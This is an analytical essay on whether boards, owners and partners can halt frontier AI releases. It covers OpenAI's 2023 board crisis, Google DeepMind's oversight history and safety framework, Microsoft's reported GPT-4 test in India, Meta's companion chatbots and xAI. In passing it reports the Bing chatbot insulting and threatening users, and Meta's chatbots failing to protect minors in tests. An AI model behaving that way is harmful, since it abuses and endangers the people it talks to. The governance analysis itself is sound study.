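Toner similarly testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She also said Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back.

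Nadella presented the offer as a response to an exodus that had already begun. He said he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". Dozens of employees had reportedly announced their resignations when the board appointed Shear, which partly supports his account. Other companies were recruiting too. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who quit, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Many people would probably have left without Microsoft's offer, but they would have gone to different companies, which would have given Altman less bargaining power.

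Nobody knows whether Microsoft would have gone through with hiring OpenAI's staff. The American Bazaar reported Nadella's testimony that hiring the team and matching its salaries and shares could have cost nearly $25 billion, almost twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI in four years. Employees may not have known that figure when they signed their letter, and its passage on Microsoft mentioned jobs but not shares. Because the directors gave in the next day, Microsoft never had to hire the staff or pay for their shares.

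### Investors without a vote

The other investors had fewer ways to put pressure on the board. Thrive Capital, which was leading the share sale, reportedly worked with Microsoft to get Altman reinstated, and the investment firms Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital reportedly tried to do the same. Some investors considered valuing their stakes at zero, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Fortune (2023) reported that Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly attacked the directors, writing that their "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have delayed the benefits of AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

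Several investors also considered suing the board. Their case would probably have been weak, given the directors' duty to the mission and the warning in the investors' own agreement. A lawsuit can still frighten directors who expect to win, because it takes years and they may have to pay lawyers. There is much less public information about these investors than about Microsoft, and most of it comes from anonymous sources. The investors probably mattered less than the staff or Microsoft.

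Investors had more influence over who would replace the directors. They reportedly drew up a list of candidates, including Bret Taylor, one of the two people the employees named in their letter. Microsoft's leaders discussed candidates with Altman in a text thread. When Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, came up, Scott answered "strong, strong no", GeekWire reported. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others.

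Microsoft had no vote, but it helped choose the people who would oversee its largest AI partner. "I proposed mostly general business leaders," Nadella testified. "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Taylor pointed out to the court that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one, and Toner also said that OpenAI had a say. But by then the directors were choosing from names that Microsoft and Altman had already discussed. Altman had proposed Taylor for the board before the crisis, according to McCauley's deposition, which Heath quotes. McCauley doubted that Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially, and she recalled that Taylor himself might have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a concern.

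### The board's threat to let OpenAI fail

Essentially, the directors' only answer to this pressure was that they would accept the company's collapse. In their letter, the employees criticized the board for Toner's remark that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission. She was still defending that view in December 2023, according to Fortune (2023).

An answer like this can work in a negotiation if the other side believes it, and Murati evidently believed that the three outside directors meant it. They owned no shares and would have lost no money if the company had collapsed, so it was hard to put pressure on them by threatening the company. On Monday night, with 97% of the staff against them, they were still refusing to resign.

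But if the directors distrusted Altman's leadership of a powerful technology, the collapse of OpenAI would have helped only by keeping him from leading the same work elsewhere. Microsoft's offer meant he would be leading it again almost immediately.

By Tuesday the directors had to choose between two bad outcomes. If they gave in, Altman would return to a company that a nonprofit still controlled, D'Angelo would stay on the board, and there would be an investigation. If they held out, Altman would probably lead most of the same people at Microsoft, with Microsoft's computers and its licence to OpenAI's existing technology. No nonprofit board would oversee him there, and Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders. A director who cared only about oversight of Altman could reasonably have preferred giving in. The directors may therefore have been sincerely willing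 to let OpenAI fail and still have been right to back down.

The directors had looked for a third outcome in brief talks about merging with Anthropic. Toner described the merger in court as "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". It might have put OpenAI's models and remaining staff under leaders the directors trusted more, but it would not have kept employees who had already decided to follow Altman.

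The same reasoning applies to a board that wants to halt a dangerous model. The board can credibly say it would rather close the company than continue if closing would end the work or delay it long enough to matter. That depends a good deal on the company's contracts. If a partner has the right to use everything the company develops, it may be able to carry on with the model the board has halted. A board could ask for a clause that suspends the partner's rights to a model during a safety stop, and should ask before the partner has paid for the computers.

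Contracts give a board much less control over what employees know. Researchers who have trained a model can train a similar one if someone gives them enough computing power. A board can only slow this down, unless other companies or governments agree not to let the work continue elsewhere.

A stop can still be useful if the staff leave, because a new organisation needs time to hire people, set up its computers and rebuild whatever the licence does not cover. Until OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, Microsoft's rights excluded AGI, so the most dangerous kind of system might have stayed with OpenAI at first. If the staff had spread out among several companies, as Murati feared, rebuilding would probably have taken longer. Such a delay helps if it gives researchers time to fix a particular fault or a government time to act, but it helps much less if the danger comes from how the new company makes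 decisions.

### Poor execution or a weak structure

The board may have lost because it carried out a defensible decision badly. The criticisms by WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal, fit this account. Toner's deposition showed that the directors had also not pulled Altman's or Brockman's personnel files or asked any investor or customer for input. They had no successor ready who supported the decision. After Murati turned against them, they reportedly approached the technology executives Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, who both declined. They then settled on Shear, whom many staff did not want.

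Several facts support this explanation and indicate that the result was not certain from the start. Employees complained in their letter about the process and the board's competence, and Murati also objected to the process. Right after the dismissal, Nadella and Scott publicly expressed confidence in OpenAI, so Microsoft may at first have been willing to work with the company under Murati. Altman also wavered, texting Murati in the early hours of Monday that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps".

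The directors also had evidence they did not publish. McCauley testified that they dismissed Altman partly because GPT-4 was tested in India without a review by the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft, and that Altman had not told the directors about it. Another reason she gave was Altman's claim that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Publishing these details might have persuaded some employees to wait. But if the directors had published all their evidence, Altman's supporters would soon have found the parts that Sutskever had not checked.

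The other explanation is that OpenAI's structure gave any board too little power to make such a decision hold, however well it was announced. The nonprofit had the right to appoint and dismiss people, but Microsoft supplied the computers and could use the technology. Employees' wealth depended on OpenAI's growth, and they could take their skills elsewhere.

The structure also caused some of the poor execution. The directors could have consulted Microsoft and interviewed more witnesses, but then Altman, who sat on the same board, would probably have found out. According to Toner's deposition, Altman had emailed the directors in April 2023 that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest, though D'Angelo's company did not meet the test for conflicts they had agreed on. With Toner's seat in doubt as well, the directors could not count on keeping their majority through a slow, open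 inquiry. They chose to act in secret, so they had no allies when they announced their decision.

A quiet inquiry by outside lawyers might have avoided part of this problem. Before naming Murati interim CEO, the directors could also have made sure she would defend the decision, since she already knew about the complaints. If she had told the staff on Friday what she had told the board, far fewer employees might have signed the letter, and Microsoft might have kept working with her. I think poor execution explains why nearly everyone turned against the board within three days.

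OpenAI's structure explains why opposition from staff, Microsoft and investors was enough to reverse the board's decision. Even a well-prepared board would have depended on Microsoft not to hire the staff who disagreed with the decision, and none of the agreements that have become public barred Microsoft from hiring them.

### What clear evidence of danger might have changed

A board that halted one model and published alarming test results would ask much less of its employees than OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Employees would keep their jobs and most of the value of their shares, and the company could go on selling its older models. Some researchers who had read the results would probably refuse to rebuild the halted model elsewhere.

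Microsoft would also have had more to lose if OpenAI's directors had publicly called a model dangerous. If it had hired the team to finish that model and the model had then caused harm, the directors' warning would have been evidence against Microsoft in court. In 2023 Microsoft could instead present its offer as rescuing a team that a clumsy board had driven away. Nadella could say he did not think the problem was safety partly because the directors had given him so little reason to think otherwise.

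Good evidence of danger would not have removed the commercial pressure, which grows the longer a stop lasts. More than a hundred of OpenAI's customers reportedly contacted Anthropic during the few days of the crisis, even though OpenAI's products were still running. The evidence would probably also have been open to dispute. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test whether they are safe. A chief executive who opposed the stop could have found experts to call the results inconclusive, and employees waiting to sell their shares would have had a reason to believe them.

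## Google DeepMind: a research subsidiary's failed attempt at independent oversight

Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 and had to bargain with its board. Google has more power over DeepMind because it bought the whole company in January 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. They asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale and then spent years negotiating for something stronger. In 2021 Google ended the talks without giving them an independent board.

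### The ethics board promised in 2014

When news of the purchase broke, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to keep the technology from being abused. The promise may have been legally binding. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 feature in The Economist's magazine 1843, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that would give the board control of AGI if DeepMind ever built it.

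Neither company published the agreement, so its strength is hard to judge. If the feature described it correctly, the board would have gained power only after somebody decided that a system was AGI, and Google would have had a strong reason to say that it wasn't. The agreement would also not have covered a dangerous system that fell short of AGI.

The board met once, in 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, according to *Supremacy* (2024) by Parmy Olson, a journalist who has covered DeepMind for years. Musk co-founded OpenAI later that year, which made him a competitor. Google never published a list of the board's members or any of its decisions.

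### What the founders asked for next

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a parent company, Alphabet, which was meant to hold several fairly independent businesses. DeepMind's founders saw an opportunity for DeepMind to become one of them, and later asked for more independence than that. Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023) describes a plan to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a fully independent board of trustees alongside the directors who ran the business. Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had told staff about the planned separation at a retreat in Scotland in 2017.

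Summaries of Olson's article mention two other options. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, lists a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. According to The Verge Today, the founders wanted the nonprofit structure because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on.

These options would have given DeepMind different powers to stop a system. In a partial spin-out, Google would have kept a stake, and the power to stop a system would have depended on who held most of the votes. A British nonprofit company, like OpenAI's nonprofit parent, would usually have had no shares for Google to buy. Independent trustees could have overruled both Google and DeepMind's executives, but only if the founding documents gave them the power to block a release or dismiss a chief executive. The drafts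 have never become public, and it is unclear from the reports whether they included either power.

Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the effort was over, according to Fudzilla. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Google pointed out that the board included Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then. He left the company the following year.

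Google's reason, according to The Verge Today, was that independence made no sense after Google had put so much money into DeepMind. DeepMind's accounts show that it lost £477 million in 2019 and that Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion DeepMind owed it that year.

It is unclear how close the founders came to winning independent oversight. Most of the published detail comes from Suleyman or from anonymous people who knew about the plans, and they had reasons to describe the talks as further along than Google's lawyers thought they were. No one has publicly established whether the 2014 agreement lapsed, or whether the executives' board replaced the one promised in that agreement.

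Even if DeepMind's founders had won independent oversight, their trustees might have been as unable to make a stop last as OpenAI's directors were in November 2023. DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and computers, and Google's own AI laboratory, Google Brain, could have hired any researchers who disagreed with the trustees.

### What a parent company controls

Google controlled nearly everything DeepMind needed to operate, most obviously its money, so it did not need to overrule DeepMind on any particular model. DeepMind reported its first profit in 2020, but its revenue came from selling research services to other Alphabet companies. Alphabet therefore decided both how much DeepMind earned and how much it could borrow.

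DeepMind also trained its models on Google's chips in Google's data centres. An engineer quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) said that Google usually responds to underperformance with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". A parent company can do the same to a subsidiary that is too cautious.

Google owns the research too. Nolan reports that in one week of June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini work, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. The departures hurt Google, but it could still train and sell Gemini. If DeepMind's leaders had quit over a dangerous model, Google would still have had the model.

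Google can also end independent oversight by moving work from one unit to another, without having to dispute the reviewers' findings. This has already happened once. In 2016 Suleyman set up a panel of outside reviewers for DeepMind's health business, which made an app for hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. The panel published annual reports, some of them critical. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the team behind the app, and the panel was shut down because it had been designed for a separate British company.

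The parent company also appoints DeepMind's leaders. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in charge of daily operations, without the title of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that this moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Both accounts may be right for now, but Pichai chose Kavukcuoglu and could replace him.

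### The merger with Google Brain

Before ChatGPT, Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from the general public, partly because executives thought it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. It opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Google's leaders had been able to hold back a product while no competitor offered one, but they gave up that caution within four months of ChatGPT's release.

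In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, under Hassabis. The two laboratories had competed for computers and researchers, and combining them let Google use both for a single family of models, Gemini. DeepMind had no trustees or outside shareholders whose consent Pichai needed. If Google had accepted the founders' proposals, he would probably have had to negotiate.

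The merger also made a later separation much harder. Until then, Google could have spun DeepMind off and kept Brain to build its products. Afterwards, an independent DeepMind would have taken Google's main AI models with it.

But Hassabis was willing to enter the product race, not simply forced into it by Pichai. His reaction to ChatGPT was "This is war. They've parked the tanks in my front yard," according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), which summarises an interview with his biographer. The merger put Hassabis in charge of Google's central AI effort, but he might also have raced OpenAI as the head of an independent DeepMind.

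Google has since moved its safety staff in the same way. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that teams working on responsible AI would move from Google Research to DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The Decoder wrote in *Google's AI consolidation continues as DeepMind takes the reins on generative models* that it expected these teams to play a larger role in developing new models as a result.

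In August 2026 Google decided to move DeepMind's responsibility team of about 90 people out again, into the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Staff told managers they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that some staff feared they would miss cybersecurity threats in new models.

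Testers may find it easier to criticise a model if they do not report to the people building it, which is an argument for the move. That argument would be stronger if Google had moved the team to an audit department or let it report to the board, because global affairs exists to defend Google's interests to governments. Pichai is also less likely to hear that he should stop a model if his own staff learn less about it.

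### The pledge not to build AI for weapons

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. The protest led Google not to renew its contract. Google also adopted a set of AI Principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. DeepMind's founders had reportedly obtained a similar promise about their own technology when they sold DeepMind to Google.

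Google removed that language from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the change in a joint post. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on national security. The argument is serious, and Google may have been right to reconsider a promise made in a different political climate. But the company's managers had written the pledge and could delete it without asking anyone.

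The consequences came fourteen months later, when Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after arguing against the deal inside the company for months. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

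Google kept the deal. In May, a group of employees in London began trying to form a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. The protesters had much less leverage than OpenAI's staff had in 2023, because they were a small minority of a very large company, no rival had offered to hire them all, and Google could replace those who left.

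### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing safety report

Directors, regulators and customers can only object to a release if they know what the tests found. Developers normally publish some of these results in a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without one. Tulsee Doshi, who directed product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google considered the release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. Google published a short model card in mid-April, and outside experts complained that it left out most of what they needed to assess the risks.

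In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking a promise it made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and other companies had promised there to be open about how they assess the risks of frontier models and whether outsiders take part. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

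The signatories objected that the public could not see the test results when the model came out. Google replied that it had run tests, which answers a somewhat different complaint. The late model card is not evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous or that Google skipped its safety work. But it weakens the idea that "experimental" is a harmless label, since anyone could use the model. The parliamentarians could embarrass Google but could not delay the release, and by August the model had been on the market for five months.

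Google's safety reporting has become more thorough. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied its newest flagship model, has sections on misuse, loss of control and tests by outsiders. The report is dated October 2026, and the first partners had access to the model from 30 September.

### How Google would decide on a stop today

Google DeepMind's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, dates from 2024. As of July 2026, the latest version listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* was 3.1. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff test a new frontier model before its first release outside Google to see whether it has reached any "critical capability levels", at which it could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. A model reaches one such level if it gives poorly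 resourced attackers real help with biological or nuclear weapons. It reaches another if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

If a model reaches one of these levels, its developers add safeguards and test how well they work. They then write a safety case, an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can release the model outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that argument.

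For misuse risks, the framework's safeguard rules apply only to outside release. Google may keep developing the model and using it internally if it judges the model adequately secured against theft. Where a model could speed up AI research or undermine human control, Google DeepMind also requires approval for "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research, but not for further training. The framework could therefore lead to a training pause only indirectly, if Google finds its security too weak to continue.

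Google also has some room to decide what counts as acceptable. Reviewers may consider whether competitors already sell equally capable models with few safeguards, since Google's release would then add little danger. This is reasonable for any single decision, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found this weakness in several of the twelve company frameworks they assessed.

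In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind does not say who the "governance function" is. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, gave DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples. All three were internal, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council. In the new section on governance, the company mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures" but does not say where the escalation ends. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) describes expert reviews before each launch but does not name the person who can refuse a launch.

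Stelling and colleagues, who wrote before version 3.1, found it unclear across the industry who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Only four of the twelve companies mentioned anything like an executive risk officer, and Google was not one of them. The commentator frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement overall because Google now tracks some risks earlier and promises stronger security. Those changes help Google notice a dangerous model but don't specify who would stop it.

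In practice, Pichai probably has the last word. Kavukcuoglu reports to him, and no published rule lets a council overrule either of them. Alphabet's board could dismiss Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes that elect that board. Brin has also come out of retirement to help build Gemini.

The framework gives nobody outside the company a veto. If a model poses an unmitigated danger to the public, Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments, but it does not promise to wait for their answer. The European Commission can still order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the EU, and California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Google's one attempt at an outside ethics council for the whole company, in 2019, was only advisory and collapsed within two weeks after employees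 objected to one of its members.

### Delays on record

There is no public record of a Google council refusing to release a finished frontier model. Google paused Gemini's ability to create images of people in 2024, but that feature was already on sale. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its promised dates in June and July 2026 and was still unreleased in early August. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed Google's neglect of coding abilities. A company can evidently survive delaying an important model by several weeks, but safety does not seem to have caused this delay.

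Gemini 4 Argon is better evidence. On 30 September 2026 Google released it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it. "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach," Kavukcuoglu wrote, as quoted in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News). Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan would get access next. Google gave no date for a general launch.

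The timing made this restriction costly. Google had gone a long time without a new flagship model, as Mills (2026) points out in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, and customers were waiting. Google's managers were thus willing to give up some early revenue for safety while they were behind their competitors. But they also planned to widen access, which made the restriction much easier to defend to shareholders and staff than an open-ended stop would be.

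### The case for integration

Google's ownership may make some systems easier to stop. An independent DeepMind would have needed to sell products quickly or raise billions from investors, who would have pressed for releases. Google has other income. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning with the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well overall without it. So Google could hold back a model for longer than either of them.

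A single chain of command also has advantages. Jungco, in *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves*, describes Kavukcuoglu as an executive who already connects DeepMind's research to Google's business customers. He was appointed for commercial reasons, but the same arrangement would make a stop easier to carry out. If Pichai ordered one, it would cover the laboratory, the cloud service and Google's own products, and no partner would have a licence to keep using the models, as Microsoft had with OpenAI's. If Page and Brin supported him, he could also ignore other shareholders. Pichai is probably better placed to make a stop last than OpenAI's directors were in 2023, but DeepMind's leaders, who know the models best, can only try to persuade him to order one.

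Hassabis may be good at persuading Pichai. He has publicly supported a slower pace of AI development, and in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* he wrote that he would keep working closely with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise DeepMind's leaders. A founder with a Nobel Prize and more than a decade inside Google may well have more influence than a board of outsiders that meets four times a year. The public cannot tell how often he has used that influence, because there would be no public record of a release he talked Pichai out of.

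However, Hassabis has not run the laboratory day to day since August 2026, and his influence depends on Pichai's willingness to listen. If Pichai refused to hold back a model, Hassabis could resign and publicly explain why. That would embarrass Google and might bring in regulators, but Google would still own the model and could release it.

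## Microsoft, Meta and xAI: releases decided by a partner or an owner

Google could refuse DeepMind an independent board because it owned DeepMind. Microsoft never owned OpenAI, and it agreed to submit new models to a joint safety board, but it reportedly tested GPT-4 on users in India without that board's approval. At Meta and xAI, safety staff had to persuade an owner who was also chief executive.

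### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the procedures of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In October 2023, Microsoft told the British government that any model reaching certain capability levels agreed by the two companies had to go to the board before its first release or its use in a product (Microsoft, 2023). Staff documented for the board how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, in some cases with outside testers. Microsoft then ran a separate review of each product, since filters and other safeguards can make a product safer than the model alone.

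Microsoft named GPT-4 as one of several models the board had reviewed. It did not give the capability levels or explain what would happen if one company wanted to release a model and the other objected.

The board also had no physical control over the models. Lokmat Times, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in June 2023 that a few teams at Microsoft had access to the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights and its own data centres, Microsoft could run a model whether or not the board had met.

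### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, said in a New York Times article that June, republished by NZ Herald, that Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

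Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw initially denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

Other evidence casts doubt on that denial. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Tasha McCauley, the former OpenAI director, gave the same test as one of her reasons for dismissing Altman. Shaw's reference to a "predecessor" is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint board's procedures dated from 2021.

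The length of the testing may explain some of the confusion. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Shaw's answer may be true of those early tests, while the former OpenAI insiders were talking about the 2022 version. None of the insiders worked for Microsoft, so their knowledge is probably second-hand, but they agree on the main point, and two of them were under oath.

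Campbell objected to the precedent, because OpenAI needed safety processes "we know are being followed reliably" before its technology became more powerful. She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk. But a board that cannot make a partner delay releasing a fairly harmless model has little reason to expect the partner to delay a dangerous one that is worth more money.

During the test, users complained on Microsoft's support forum about the chatbot's behaviour, months before the new Bing opened to the wider public in February 2023. OpenAI also warned Microsoft against launching it so early, according to the report that Lokmat Times carried. Microsoft launched it anyway. Within days the chatbot was insulting and threatening users, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations, though it later relaxed the limit. OpenAI had built the underlying model, but Microsoft decided when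 to release the product and how far to restrict it.

One bypassed review is weak evidence of a general habit of ignoring the board. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the India test was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article. He also said more broadly that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, but a safety board might approve most models quickly because most are safe enough.

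### What Altman told the directors about the safety board

OpenAI's directors did not sit on the Deployment Safety Board and depended on Altman to tell them what it decided. In the winter of 2022, he told them that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal.

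The published accounts do not establish whether the safety board had rejected the other two enhancements or had not yet reviewed them. If the board had rejected them, Altman's statement hid a decision to stop. If it had not yet reviewed them, he exaggerated the progress of the reviews, which is bad but less serious. Either way, the directors would have believed that somebody had checked two changes that nobody had approved, so they had no reason to ask for a halt.

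OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations about the India test, according to Windows Central. In 2024, a spokesperson had told The New York Times only that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

The joint board was still part of OpenAI's release process in autumn 2023, when Murati and Altman discussed whether GPT-4 Turbo needed its review. It is unclear what happened to the board afterwards, and neither company seems to have announced that it closed. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has a chapter on how Microsoft makes its own release decisions, and OpenAI now relies on its internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its nonprofit's board. Each company can therefore review a model separately, but this does not give OpenAI a veto over Microsoft's products.

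### Zuckerberg's control of Meta

Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta and is its chair and chief executive. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, while the shares the public buys carry one, so he has about 61% of the votes but owns only about 13% of the company. Meta's directors could legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them with directors who would reappoint him, a power no shareholder had over OpenAI's directors.

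Zuckerberg can also rearrange Meta's research as he likes. In June 2025 he gathered its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of that company. In August Meta split the division into four groups, one of which was FAIR, the research laboratory it had founded in 2013. In October it cut about 600 jobs across the division. FAIR's researchers had no bargaining power comparable to that of DeepMind's founders, who had spent years negotiating with Google over their independence.

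### Meta's chatbots and teenagers

The most detailed evidence of how Zuckerberg treats safety advice concerns chatbots that act as companions or romantic partners. Staff who studied the risk recommended limits, and Zuckerberg, who has voting control of Meta, had to decide whether to accept them. The danger from these chatbots differs from that of a model that helps build weapons.

Meta's rules for these products first caused a scandal in August 2025, when an internal document became public. The document allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passage.

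New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained internal Meta emails and messages through a lawsuit. Reuters reported on 27 January 2026 that, according to these documents, Zuckerberg had approved giving minors access to AI companions even though safety staff had warned that the chatbots could engage in sexual interactions. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg, rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff".

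Zuckerberg favoured blocking sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers, but otherwise argued for "choice and non-censorship" and fewer restrictions than the safety teams proposed, according to Storyboard18. Messages from March 2024 suggest that he also opposed parental controls. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes one employee who "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off. The leaders of the generative AI group resisted, and employees described the refusal in their messages as a "Mark decision".

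Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, warned that sexualised conversations could become the main way teenagers used the chatbots and that the public would react badly. Despite his seniority, Clegg could advise Zuckerberg but had no power to hold back the product.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone rejected the allegations and said New Mexico had relied on selected documents and misrepresented how the company made its decisions. The objection is partly fair, because the state chose the messages to win a case, and some of them record what employees understood Zuckerberg to want, not his own words. Still, the documents describe several separate disagreements, and in each Zuckerberg wanted fewer limits than his safety staff did.

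At the trial, Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified about Meta's internal tests. The chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation in nearly 70% of cases, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. Testers usually try to provoke failures, so this figure does not measure how often ordinary conversations went wrong, but the tests do show that Meta could find the problem itself.

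In January 2026, shortly before the documents became public, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a version with parental controls. Meta could do this without asking a partner or negotiating with investors. But the announcement came almost two years after the messages about parental controls, when the company was facing a trial.

New Mexico then sought a check on Meta that Zuckerberg could not vote down. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the state was asking the court to appoint a child safety monitor for at least five years, at Meta's expense. The monitor could investigate Meta's internal systems, receive confidential reports from employees and publish its findings. Meta answered that the demands would "infringe on parental rights" and restrict free expression, and that singling out one company ignored the hundreds of other apps teenagers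 use. A monitor with these powers could tell a judge that Meta was ignoring its safety staff, which no one inside Meta can do without risking their job.

Meta's rules for its most capable models do not make up for the lack of an independent voice. Stelling and colleagues found no mention of an executive risk officer in Meta's or xAI's safety framework, and only a brief mention of a similar role in Microsoft's. They also scored seven of the twelve companies zero on involving internal auditors. A risk officer at Meta would report to Zuckerberg, directly or through the board he elects, but would create a record that a court or regulator could demand.

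### Musk's control of xAI

When Campbell testified for Musk's side, she conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and was its chief executive and largest shareholder. He incorporated it in Nevada as a public benefit corporation, but xAI had given up that status by May 2024, a few months after he first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI did not announce the change, and a year later Musk's lawyers were still describing it as a public benefit corporation.

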